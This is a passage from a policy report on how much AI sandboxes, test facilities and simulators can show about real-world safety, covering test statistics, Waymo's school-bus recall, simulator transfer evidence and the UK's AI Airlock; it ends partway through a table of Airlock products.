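where 7.85 follows from the chosen levels of confidence. Spain had 12 products. If the true rates were 2% and 1%, each group would need about 2,300. Measuring each product's error rate by audit, instead of waiting for incidents, would reduce the numbers a great deal. About 63 products per group would be enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, although errors are only a step on the way to harm.

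A single national sandbox is unlikely to reach 196 products soon, but 27 countries with 12 products each would have 324 in total. The countries would have to record incidents in the same way and track a similar number of products outside the sandboxes. Their recommendation of 4 December encourages them to work out together how to evaluate sandboxes, and that would be a good time to agree on these methods, before most of the AI sandboxes open.

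Even a well-run study could underestimate a sandbox's benefit. Firms outside Spain's sandbox can read the 16 guides that came out of it, and if the guides make their products safer too, the difference in safety between them and the participating firms will shrink.

### Learning without a measured effect

That possibility gives supporters their best reply to the lack of evidence. The main purpose of a sandbox may be to improve the rules rather than the products inside it. A dozen systems are a tiny share of the market, but a rule or guide applies to all the systems in its field. If watching those dozen helps a regulator write a better rule, the public could benefit far more than a comparison of participants would show. Learning about the rules is also the stated aim of the AI Airlock, the UK's medical sandbox.

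Regulators have to write rules for AI whether or not anyone has measured the effect of sandboxes. Officials who have watched firms try to apply a requirement should know more about it than officials who have only read the firms' submissions. That is a good reason to run sandboxes even without a controlled trial, just as building inspectors visit new kinds of sites without one.

But that reply only gives a government a reason to pay for a sandbox. It doesn't give a hospital a reason to trust an AI scribe that has been through one. Officials may also learn the wrong things. If Allen is right about capture, they may adopt the industry's view of the risks and write it into rules for everyone, which would do more damage than one bad product. And if they could have learned the same things from a few meetings with developers, the sandbox wasn't worth its cost.

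Outsiders can check claims about learning more easily than claims about safety, if regulators keep the right records. Before a trial, officials could record which requirements they expect to cause trouble and which failures they expect. Afterwards, they could publish what surprised them and which rules or guides they changed as a result. Such a record would make Spain's guides more persuasive, because readers could tell which advice came from watching the 12 systems and which the agency could have written without them.

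## How many test cases would show that a system is safe, and which cases must they be?

A hospital choosing an AI scribe needs to know how often it makes dangerous mistakes. A trial might show this, but what officials have learned about the rules won't. Suppose a few clinics use a scribe for 250 consultations, the number Utah set for the first phase of a medical trial in its sandbox. Reviewers compare each note with a recording and find no failures, meaning errors that could injure the patient if the doctor missed them. What the hospital can conclude depends partly on the number of consultations and partly on which ones they were.

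### What a clean test proves

If the scribe fails in a fraction *p* of consultations, and the consultations are independent of one another, it has a chance of 1 − p of passing any one of them and (1 − p)^n of passing all n. Statisticians usually look for the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The shortcut 3/n works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 250 cases, it gives a 95% upper limit of 1.2% on the failure rate.

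At a rate of 1.2%, a million consultations would produce about 12,000 dangerous notes. If doctors missed a tenth of these errors, and a tenth of the missed errors injured someone, about 120 patients would be injured. To bring the limit down to 1 in 10,000, the scribe would have to complete about 30,000 test consultations without a failure. At that rate, a million consultations would produce 100 dangerous notes and, on the same assumptions, one injury.

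| Clean cases | Failure rate still possible | Failures in a million uses at that rate | Chance that a system failing 1 time in 1,000 passes every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 12,000 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | almost none |

The 1.2% figure is an upper limit, not a forecast, and the scribe's true failure rate may be far lower. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that "95% confidence" means that if the rate were above the limit, testers would have had at most a 5% chance of seeing no failures. This is easily mistaken for a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit. To calculate the probability that the scribe is safe, testers would also need to state how likely that seemed before the test.

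Small tests are still useful for catching frequent failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, defends them on this ground against critics who consider safety tests nearly worthless. If one note in seven contained a seriously wrong sentence, as in the earlier estimate, checking 20 notes would give a 95% chance of finding at least one such note. Testers need more cases as the product improves, or if a hospital wants to compare two products. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,700 cases per system to have an 80% chance of telling a system that fails 1% of the time from one that fails 0.5% of the time.

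A single failure loosens the limit. With one failure in 250 cases, it rises from 1.2% to about 1.9%.

### Driverless cars

In the best-known use of this arithmetic, *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. Americans were dying in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without causing a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

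That figure is the minimum, because it assumes the fleet never kills anyone. If the fleet's death rate were the same as that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that nobody could show by test driving before release that a fleet is safe from fatal crashes. Injuries would take far fewer miles to test because they are more common. Human drivers were causing 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the fleet's injury rate is as low as theirs.

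Waymo, the American robotaxi company, has since driven about as far as RAND's minimum. Its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, but they did so after release, while carrying paying passengers in five urban areas. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. It says it still hasn't driven enough to detect a significant difference in deaths alone. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads, and that much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its research partners.

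An AI scribe is easier to test than a car, because consultations are plentiful. Ten doctors who each see 25 patients a day would produce 30,000 consultations in about six months, the length of many sandbox trials. But someone has to check the notes, and at ten minutes each, that would take 5,000 hours, or about a year for three reviewers.

### The mix of cases

Even 30,000 clean consultations support a limit only for consultations like those in the test. Suppose the scribe fails in 0.1% of ordinary consultations and in 20% of unusual ones, such as those where an interpreter is speaking for the patient. In the sandbox, 1% of consultations are unusual. In general use, 5% are:

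sandbox: 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 20% ≈ 0.3%

general use: 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 20% ≈ 1.1%

The failure rate more than triples although the scribe hasn't changed. A sandbox could easily have too few unusual cases, because the clinics that volunteer may be better organised than most, and patients who struggle with the language may be less likely to consent. With a failure rate of 0.3%, the scribe would have a 47% chance of completing 250 sandbox consultations without a failure.

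The shift also weakens the upper limit. A clean run of 250 can't rule out a scribe that fails in every unusual consultation and in 0.2% of the others, because its overall failure rate in the sandbox would be just under 1.2%. In general use, that scribe would fail 5.2% of the time. If a kind of patient never appears in the test, the clean run sets no limit on the failure rate for those patients.

A random sample can miss small groups. A group that makes up 1% of users has an 8% chance (0.99^250) of being absent from a sample of 250. On average, the sample would include two or three of them, too few to learn much about the group. Even if the scribe failed for 20% of the group, there would be a 61% chance that the test included none of those failures.

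Wiesbrock (2026) argues in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* that tests of AI have to be complete and representative, meaning that they should include every important kind of input, in proportion to how often it occurs. In the paper's example, an image classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who chooses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who chooses 100 of cats and 900 of dogs measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there would be 90.7%.

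Kaur found a mismatch of this kind in two widely used sets of prompts for testing whether language models refuse harmful requests. The test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled a sample of 9,089 real queries, so a low failure rate on them doesn't show how often a model would fail in ordinary use. The mismatch doesn't make them bad tests, since they should look like attacks and most real users aren't attackers.

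### Where the formula's assumptions break down

The formula treats the 250 consultations as 250 separate pieces of evidence. If ten doctors contribute 25 each, they are worth less than that, because a scribe that copes with one doctor's clear speech will probably cope with it every time. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of cases by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where *m* is the number of cases per doctor and *ρ* measures how alike one doctor's cases are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With m = 25 and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 250 consultations are worth about 74, and the upper limit rises from 1.2% to about 4%. Kaur warns that this correction is only approximate for tests without failures, but clustering always makes a clean run easier to get by luck. Adding doctors would therefore help more than adding consultations from the same ones.

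What testers count also matters. In a 2023 safety test of Anthropic's Claude 2 model, which Kaur examines, the developers sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a harmful answer. Estimating how often users would receive a harmful answer requires knowing how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, which the published figures don't show.

The formula also assumes that the system stays the same. If a company collects 30,000 clean cases over a year but updates the scribe every month, each version has passed only 2,500, which supports a limit of about 1 in 830 instead of 1 in 10,000. The company can pool the versions if it has good reason, from outside the test, to think that the updates didn't make the scribe worse. Waymo pools miles from different software releases for most of its crash statistics because each release has too few on its own. It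 uses separate methods to judge whether a new release is ready.

If reviewers notice only half of the dangerous errors, finding none in 250 notes supports an upper limit of 2.4% on the rate of such errors, twice the nominal limit. False alarms make the scribe look less safe than it is. Suppose it fails once in 10,000 consultations and reviewers wrongly flag 1% of good notes. Among 30,000 notes, they would flag about 300 good ones and at most three bad ones, so a second, more careful reviewer would have to check all the flagged notes before anyone could estimate the failure rate.

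Finally, the calculation assumes that the company can't choose among several tests. A scribe with a true failure rate of 1% has an 8% chance of passing 250 cases without a failure. If its maker runs ten such tests, the chance that at least one has no failures is 57%. Reusing cases causes a similar problem. If a scribe fails on a recording and its maker fixes it for that recording, passing the same recording later shows only that the fix worked. A sandbox authority could prevent both problems by fixing the number of cases in advance, requiring the company to report every run, and keeping fresh cases for the final test. The draft EU rules don't require any of these measures.

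### Stratified sampling

If testers know which cases are likely to cause trouble, they can decide how many of each kind to include instead of waiting for them to turn up. In the example above, if the scribe fails in 20% of consultations with interpreters, testing 14 of those consultations would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Testers would need about 1,500 consultations to have the same chance of seeing such a failure if they took consultations as they came in the sandbox.

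When the total is fixed, this raises the upper limit on the failure rate. If half of the 250 consultations are unusual and all 250 pass, the limit is 2.4% for each kind, compared with 1.2% from an ordinary clean run. But the 2.4% holds for any mix of the two kinds, whereas the 1.2% rose to 5.2% when the mix shifted. The even split seems better for a product that is about to spread to new clinics.

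Testers who have measured a failure rate for each group can also weight the rates by how common the groups are in the field. Both of Wiesbrock's testers would have arrived at 90.7% this way. But weighting requires data about the field. Waymo adjusts its human crash rates to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Crash rates are also generally higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because the available mileage data for human drivers are annual averages.

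Five kinds of accent, four medical specialties and three levels of background noise make 60 groups, and showing a failure rate below 1% in each would take about 18,000 test cases without a failure. Wiesbrock proposes building a statistical model of the conditions a system will meet, including how they depend on one another, and drawing test cases from it. His main example is a self-driving train. With the model, testers don't have to enter a probability for each combination of conditions by hand, but they still have to identify the conditions, and stratified sampling can't ensure that a group is tested if nobody listed it.

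### Searching for failures

Testers can also choose cases likely to cause errors, for example by testing the scribe on mumbled drug names or patients who contradict themselves. This is usually the quickest way to find faults, but the result is harder to interpret when testers find none.

Kaur responds by asking how well the search separates dangerous systems from acceptable ones. Suppose a team would find a harmful failure in 90% of dangerous systems and in 10% of acceptable ones. An unsuccessful search is then nine times as likely with an acceptable system as with a dangerous one. Testers would need about 4,400 cases without a failure to get equally strong evidence from a passive test of whether a system fails once in 1,000 cases or once in 2,000. But if the team would also find a failure in 85% of acceptable systems, an unsuccessful search is only 1.5 times as likely with an acceptable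 system and provides very little evidence that the system is acceptable.

To find out how good a search is, the team has to try it on a system with a known fault. A sandbox could do this with little effort by giving the testers a scribe that someone has secretly altered to drop the word "null" now and then. Kaur notes that developers often build such reference systems but almost never report how often their searches succeed on them. A search counts as one trial, however many inputs the testers try, because each attempt builds on the last. It also doesn't show how often failures will happen in use. Twenty failures among 100 hand-picked cases could mean failure in 20% of consultations or in one in a million.

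*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn something about how often a model will fail from a test with no failures. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a question that got a harmless answer once may still have a small chance of getting a harmful one. The researchers estimated that chance for each question in a test set, then used the ten riskiest questions to forecast how the highest risk would grow with more questions. In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, they used 900 questions to forecast the highest risk among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

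An error of a factor of ten is large, and it can make a system look safer than it is. The method also assumes that test questions come from the same source as questions in actual use, so it helps when a test has too few cases but not when it has the wrong ones.

### Using earlier evidence

Testers usually know something about a product before they test it. The scribe may have passed laboratory tests, or its maker may have sold a similar one for years. With Bayesian statistics, testers can use this evidence to set a starting probability that the system is acceptable, then update that probability with the test results.

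Kaur shows how much earlier evidence can reduce the number of test cases needed. Suppose a regulator considers releasing a dangerous system 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, and has to decide whether a system fails 1% or 0.5% of the time. If both rates seem equally likely before testing, the regulator needs 915 cases without a failure to approve the system. If earlier evidence makes the lower rate ten times as likely as the higher one, 458 are enough.

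When a test produces few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on what the testers assumed beforehand. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that extra assumptions risk "dangerously unsound reasoning". It proposes stating only what the earlier evidence supports and assuming the worst about everything else.

Suppose earlier evidence justifies 90% confidence that a scribe fails at most once in 100,000 consultations, and the regulator's limit is 1 in 10,000. The most pessimistic assumption consistent with that evidence puts the other 10% just above the limit, where an unsafe scribe is most likely to pass every test. About 8,300 cases without a failure would then raise the probability that the scribe is within the limit to 95%, compared with the 30,000 that the simple formula requires. If the earlier evidence justified only 50% confidence,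 it would take about 32,700. Earlier evidence can therefore replace many test cases, but only if it is strong. A company's own optimism shouldn't count towards the 90%, and laboratory results can count only if they also hold in the clinic.

### Weighting failures by severity

A misspelt name and a wrong dose shouldn't count equally. Testers can weight each error by severity and add up the results, which makes the score more relevant to patients. But weighting can't reveal severe errors that the test was too small to detect. Suppose a severe error counts 1,000 times as much as a minor one, and a test of 250 notes finds minor errors in 5% of notes and no severe ones. The measured score is 0.05 per note, but the true score could be as high as 12, because the test can't rule out severe errors in 1.2% of notes.

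Another approach is to count less serious events, which are more common, and infer the rate of serious ones from them. This works only if the ratio between the two is stable, and a new technology may change that ratio. Waymo's figures imply that, in the areas where it operates, about one in 18 injury crashes involving human drivers is serious or fatal, compared with about one in 60 for its own cars. Differences in how the two sets of crashes are reported may explain part of that gap. The difference favours Waymo, but another system could have fewer minor crashes and more deadly ones. Testers can't know the ratio for a new system until they have counted its serious injuries.

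## What can simulators and testing facilities show about behaviour in the world?

Testers shouldn't have to wait for a new system to injure people before they judge it, and they can stage many dangerous situations safely. For example, they can send a virtual child into the road ten thousand times in a simulator, or use a dummy on a proving ground. How much they can conclude about a real child on a real street depends on how closely the test matches the real event, which they have to measure separately.

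The case for staging is strong. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) points out that road tests expose other road users to the failures testers are looking for, and that testers may have to collect the evidence again after a software change. In a simulator, they can repeat a rare and dangerous situation exactly, at low cost, and run many copies at once. Repetition also helps them find causes. If a car brakes late on a wet road at dusk, an engineer can replay the scene with a dry road, then in daylight, and see which change makes the fault disappear. On a public road, the same conditions might not recur for months.

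### What the EU's testing facilities offer

The EU's four TEFs have sites in 16 member states. The European Commission puts their combined budget at over €220 million. Half comes from the EU's Digital Europe Programme and half from other public funds or the partners' own resources, according to the European Digital Innovation Hubs Network's *Testing and Experimentation Facilities (TEFs)*.

In health, 52 partners from nine countries, coordinated by the Charité hospital in Berlin, offer laboratories, data, computing power and "living labs", according to Health Data Hub's *TEF-Health*. The farming facility, agrifoodTEF, tests robots and software in simulation and on working farms. AI-MATTERS lets makers of industrial robots test them on a realistic production line. CitCom.ai covers energy, transport and other city services.

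A customer of agrifoodTEF describes its product and target market. The staff then match the customer with experts and equipment, draw up a test plan, run the tests, and provide an independent report that the customer can show to buyers and partners. Small companies pay a reduced price or nothing. For a firm of twenty people that cannot afford its own test farm, this may be the only way to try a robot on a farm before selling it.

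The published results are mostly counts of activity. TEF-Health's *Impact* lists 158 contracted services for 100 organisations, nearly all of them small or medium-sized. It also reports that products gained an average of 0.9 technology readiness levels per service, but a product close to market can still be dangerous. By December 2025, agrifoodTEF had negotiated more than 450 services with customers. In a review of its ethical, legal and social services, agrifoodTEF describes the findings as preliminary and cautions against treating them as statistically generalisable.

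Futurium's *agrifoodTEF, where Europe tests its AI future* reports that AgroWizard, a system that measures trees from camera images, processed up to 10,000 trees an hour, compared with a few hundred by hand. The article also reports that the system reduced human errors, but it gives no error rate for either method.

A testing and experimentation facility (TEF) lacks a regulator's authority, so it can't stop a trial, order a developer to fix a fault or protect anyone from a fine. agrifoodTEF says it takes part in sandboxes as a partner, "not as a legal authority". LNE, a French testing laboratory, says that TEF services can still lead to CE marking, but only after the usual conformity assessment.

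The organisers' comparison with Euro NCAP also doesn't hold for the publication of results. A car buyer can look up a bad rating, but TEF-Health publishes totals, and shows even its customers' countries only in broad bands so that nobody can identify them. Companies that want confidential help with a prototype need that discretion, but a hospital can't use the published figures to choose between two products.

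### From benchmark to street

Developers usually test in stages, each of which removes an assumption that the previous one relied on. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) sets out the sequence for machines that act in the physical world. For example, a driverless car has to stop for a school bus while children get on, and stay stopped until the bus pulls in its stop arm.

The first stage is an offline benchmark. Developers show the software thousands of recorded images and count how often it recognises a bus with its lights flashing, so they no longer have to assume that it can. But the recordings are fixed, so the software's decisions don't affect what it sees next. Software that would let a car creep forward, lose sight of the stop arm and then decide that the bus had finished its stop would still do well on this test.

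Simulation removes that assumption because the car's decisions change the scene. Testers can also run the same software that the company will install in its cars, which is called software-in-the-loop testing. They have to assume instead that the simulator's streets, cameras, brakes and other drivers behave like real ones.

Next, testers connect real devices to the simulated street, a method called hardware-in-the-loop testing, to check whether the car's own computer and brakes respond in time. At 50 km/h, a delay of 0.3 seconds adds about four metres to the stopping distance, and a simulation on an office computer may not include that delay. The scenery is still artificial, but a faulty command now moves a real machine and can hurt someone. Singh and colleagues want an emergency stop that works independently of the software under test, so that a stop command can't get stuck in the same queue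 as other commands.

In a supervised field trial, the car drives on real streets instead of through artificial scenery, with someone ready to intervene. Testers still have to assume that the trial's streets, seasons and passengers resemble those the car will encounter after deployment, and that the supervisor's corrections aren't hiding faults.

Monitoring after release removes the need to assume that conditions stay as they were during the trial, but it still relies on somebody noticing a failure and repairing it before it does serious damage.

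Earlier stages of testing remain useful even when later ones follow. A field trial may never reveal a timing fault in the software if nobody recorded the right data, while a simulator can replay the fault repeatedly. But a simulator can't show how fast a physical relay opens.

### Does the simulator agree with the road?

Transfer evidence shows by measurement that results in the test environment match results in the field. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues distinguish two ways a simulator can mislead. It creates false confidence if a car passes in simulation but fails on the road, which can kill people. It creates a false alarm if the car fails in simulation but does fine on the road, which only wastes engineers' time.

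A single figure for agreement can hide the difference. Suppose a company runs 200 scenarios in a simulator and repeats them all on a track. In the simulator, the car fails 20 scenarios, and it fails 12 of those again on the track. Of the 180 that it passed in the simulator, it fails nine on the track. The two agree in 183 cases out of 200, or 91.5%. But the car failed 21 scenarios on the track, and the simulator missed nine of them:

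missed failures = 9 ÷ (12 + 9) ≈ 43%

Engineers have good reason to rerun scenarios that the car failed, because they want to fix the failures, and doing so exposes false alarms. To find false passes, they also have to rerun scenarios that the car passed, which is duller work because most will pass again.

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured how closely four kinds of test agreed for a small model car with a camera and a depth sensor. The task was to drive around indoor tracks a few metres across, past fixed obstacles. The first kind of test was pure simulation. In the second, the real car moved around the track while its software received only simulated images. The third, called mixed reality, added virtual obstacles to the real car's camera and sensor data. The fourth was entirely real.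 The researchers ran hundreds of tests with two kinds of driving software.

Pure simulation understated how much the car's behaviour varied in reality, because the simulated car moved too neatly. Using the real car made the movement more realistic, but the software still received artificial images, and differences in the images changed the car's driving more than differences in how it moved. Mixed reality came closest to the real tests and was the only substitute that reproduced the real failures. These tests used a model car in a laboratory, so the order of the methods may not hold for full-size cars in city traffic. But the result suggests spending money first on realistic sensor data.

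Studies of robot arms have measured how closely simulated results match real ones. *WorldComposer* (2026) compared four robot-control models in simulation and reality on three tasks, and found a correlation of 0.91 between the two sets of success rates. A simulator that overstated every success rate by 20 percentage points could still have a perfect correlation, but here the simulated and real rates were also close to equal. *DREAM* (2026) found that success rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points lower in simulation than on the real robot, although the simulator still ranked the models correctly.

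*Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) found a less encouraging result when it compared how five models ranked in an existing simulator and on real robots. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, was 0.60. Five models make ten pairs, so if there were no ties, the rankings agreed on eight pairs and disagreed on two. A developer could use the simulator to drop the worst candidates but might well misidentify the best one.

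These comparisons rest on few real trials, because real trials are slow. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) used 16 to 27 real trials for each version of a model, and gives this small number as one reason some simulated and real success rates differed. With 20 trials and a true success rate of 50%, chance alone will typically put the measured rate off by about 11 percentage points.

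A more basic limitation for safety is that the robot studies cover common failures, while safety claims usually concern failures that happen once in thousands of attempts. The studies compare how often a robot packs a toy or threads a rope, and robots still fail at such tasks often enough for a short test to catch it. A simulator can be right about common failures and wrong about rare ones, because rare failures often come from something its makers didn't think to model, such as glare off the wet stop arm of a school bus.

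The wider literature has the same gap. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the difference between simulated and real driving tests. About three-quarters tried to reduce the difference. Nearly all reported some check, but only 61 measured more than one area where something could go wrong, such as what the sensors pick up, how the car drives, how it moves, and whether it crashes. Making the simulated picture more realistic doesn't prove that the car would pass and fail the same tests on the road.

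### School buses in Austin

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's robotaxis began driving past stopped school buses. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The cars had long had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. The two interacted badly, so the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it and drive the car on to clear the road.

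Waymo noticed the first known case, which occurred on 22 September, through its monitoring on the road. Its engineers found the cause in October and wrote a fix, which Waymo installed in all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November "following successful validation". The filing does not describe the validation. Waymo counted 12 traffic citations and no collisions related to the fault. It recalled the software for 3,067 vehicles in December.

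In early December, the school district in Austin, Texas, lent Waymo a car park and seven buses of different makes for four hours, and Waymo brought two cars. A district official told School Transportation News that "another two or three violations" followed (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). Waymo told The Independent that it had worked with the district to collect data on light patterns and conditions, and that its performance had improved materially.

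Testing a car alone can miss errors made by the remote staff who assist it. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings on one such case. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up children. It then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who helps when the car's software is uncertain: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so human drivers did no better that morning. A test of the car alone, in a simulator or a car park, could have shown it stopping correctly every time. To catch the error, testers would have had to include the remote assistants, with their usual workload and video quality.

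In November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal query, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had been adequate. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified came after the date Waymo gave for completing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one incident the Austin district recorded, a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying it has had no citations since March, and notes that a query is not a finding that the fix failed.

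Staged tests are still useful. The August fault came from an interaction between an old feature and a new one, and rerunning the same scenes with every release is a good way to catch such faults. A scene in which the bus keeps its arm out for a full minute might have caught it. Two other Waymo recalls in 2026 concerned cars that could drive into standing water on faster roads and into closed construction zones on freeways. A proving ground can reproduce both conditions without risk to anyone, but it is hard to think of testing for them before a car encounters them on the road.

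### The lowest grade

Singh and colleagues propose a rule for combining evidence when some kinds are good and others are poor or missing, as in the Austin case. They list 15 dimensions of evidence from a test environment, including how realistic the sensor data are, how faithfully the set-up reproduces timing, whether someone else could rerun the test, and whether anyone has compared the results with field data. For a given safety claim, a reviewer grades each dimension Absent, Weak, Moderate or Strong. Strong requires documented measurements that others can inspect. Moderate means that the capability is plausible for the claim but the validation is incomplete. A dimension with too little public information to grade counts as Absent when the reviewer judges the claim.

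The claim can then be no stronger than the lowest grade among the dimensions it needs:

L(D) = min e(d), taken over every d in Rel(D)

Here *D* is the claim about deployment, such as "this car is safe in city traffic". Rel(D) is the set of dimensions essential to the claim, meaning that a failure in any one of them would defeat the argument. The grade for dimension *d* is e(d), and L(D) is the highest grade the claim can have.

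One of their examples uses CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Suppose a company's software completes a large set of simulated city drives with few collisions, and the company claims that its car is therefore safe on city streets. Testers can vary the scenes at will and move them to other tools, so controllability and portability are Strong. Sensor realism is Moderate, and so is reproducibility if some of the simulator's versions or files are missing. Nobody has measured the timing on the car's own hardware or compared the results with real drives, so timing and transfer are both Weak. The claim needs both, and therefore:

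L(D) = Weak

If a reviewer scored the six grades from 0 to 3 and averaged them, the result would be 2, or Moderate, which would not show that two measurements were missing. Under the rule, running a million more simulated drives would not raise the cap. Measuring the timing alone would not raise it either, because transfer would still be Weak. If the company improved both timing and transfer to Strong, the cap would rise to Moderate, and sensor realism would be the next thing to improve.

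The results can still support the narrower claim that this version of the software handled these recorded scenes in this simulator. This claim doesn't need transfer evidence because it isn't about roads, and it can be Strong if the company kept complete records of the scenes and results. An engineer could use it to decide whether a new version is ready for the track, as long as the company can rerun the same scenes.

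Singh and colleagues consider a detector that spots cyberattacks on a water treatment testbed containing real controllers. The evidence for its performance there may be excellent, but the claim that it would protect another town's plant is Weak, because that plant has different equipment and different ways in for an attacker. The claim that a robot arm can work safely beside people is also Weak if the arm has high success rates in simulation but nobody has measured how hard it presses when it touches someone.

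L(D) is a cap, not a probability of safety. A claim graded Strong could still be false, because the evidence on each dimension might be good while the combination fails, as when two sound components share a faulty clock. A claim graded Weak might be true, because the car could be safe even though nobody has tested it properly. The grades are also judgments about the set-ups described, made without new experiments, so two careful reviewers could disagree about whether a comparison on 20 real drives deserves Weak or Moderate.

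The choice of dimensions leaves even more room for argument. A company that leaves timing out of Rel(D) gets a better grade, and the only safeguard is a reviewer who asks why it is missing. Singh and colleagues also list the behaviour of operators among the unsolved problems of testing, but none of the 15 dimensions covers it specifically, so a reviewer could grade a robotaxi service on all of them and never consider the assistant in Michigan. Because the rule uses only the lowest grade, a claim with one Weak dimension gets the same result as a claim with ten.

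Singh and colleagues graded whole families of test environments against full deployment claims, and none was rated Strong for sensor realism, for the realism of the machine's physical response, or for transfer. A claim that needs any of the three can be rated no higher than Moderate with today's typical methods, although an individual company could do better by collecting the necessary measurements.

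The company could instead change the machine so that safety depends on something easier to test. A farm robot might have a bumper switch that cuts the power when it touches anything. If the robot moves slowly enough for this to prevent injury, the company has to show that the switch works in mud, that the power goes off, and how far the robot rolls afterwards, rather than that its camera recognises every child in long grass. A test farm can measure all three in an afternoon. This approach fails if the safety device relies on the same camera the robot uses to recognise people, because mud on the lens would then disable both protections.

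### A supervised test can still be a bad one

Singh and colleagues assess regulatory sandboxes, among other environments, and distinguish supervised procedure from technical validation. A sandbox's plans, approvals and reports document the procedure. Technical validation means measuring whether the system performs as claimed in conditions that match its use. A project can have one without the other. For example, officials might approve every step of a car trial in which the simulated camera is never tested in low sun.

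Good records make technical evidence more useful. Waseem, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering a Governance-Aware AI Sandbox*, built a shared platform in Finland on which companies and universities can try out AI systems. They too distinguish this kind of technical sandbox from a regulatory one. The platform stores approvals and logs of who did what as part of the evidence, so a later reader can trace how an experiment came about. With such a log, a company would find it harder to run a test ten times and report only the best result, provided every run goes through the platform, but reviewers would still need another way to judge whether the test was hard enough.

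Singh and colleagues note that omitting failed scenarios from an exit report can make the results appear to support a different conclusion, even when every remaining record is authentic.

Sandboxes and TEFs could make up for each other's weaknesses. A sandbox authority can ask for tests that a paying customer might not order. It could require the company to state its safety claim at the start and list the evidence needed to support it. After the simulations, officials could randomly select scenarios that the system passed and have a TEF repeat them with the real machine. The company wouldn't know in advance which scenarios they would pick, and the authority could include all the results in the exit report.

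## What did the UK's medical AI sandbox find outside controlled tests?

The MHRA's AI Airlock has produced one direct comparison between a controlled test and ordinary use. A company ran its AI scribe on simulated consultations and then on real ones. Both of the scribe's safeguards worked in the simulations, but one made no significant difference in the real consultations. Most of the Airlock's other findings come from controlled data or expert discussions, so they are weaker evidence of how products behave in use.

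### How the Airlock tests products

The Airlock's pilot ran from spring 2024 to March 2025. The MHRA accepted five of the 40 applicants, and four completed the programme (MHRA, *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report*, 2025). The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026, although some testing and analysis continued until May. The MHRA chose seven products from 51 applications, about three-quarters of which came from micro and small firms (MHRA, *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report*, 2026).

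The Airlock has three test settings, and their names can mislead. A "simulation" is a workshop where regulators, clinicians, developers and patient representatives discuss scenarios. In a "virtual" test, a company runs its software on controlled data. A "real-world" test takes place in a clinical setting but doesn't affect care. The MHRA says these real-world tests use retrospective or synthetic data and are not clinical investigations.

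Four of the seven products were examined only in workshops. According to the MHRA's programme report, the other three had both virtual and real-world tests. But the companies' own accounts, in the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), describe real-world tests of only one, the AI scribe TORTUS.

| Product | What it does | Evidence from the second phase |
|---|---|---|
| TORTUS | Drafts notes of consultations | Measured on simulated and real consultations |
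| PANProfiler Colorectal | Looks for a DNA-repair defect in images of bowel tumours | Measured on cases from one hospital |
| Safe Summarisation | Summarises hospital notes | Measured on synthetic notes |
| Octopath | Finds and counts cells in images of tumours | Workshop discussion |
| DeepX AI | Helps to triage suspicious skin lesions | Workshop discussion |
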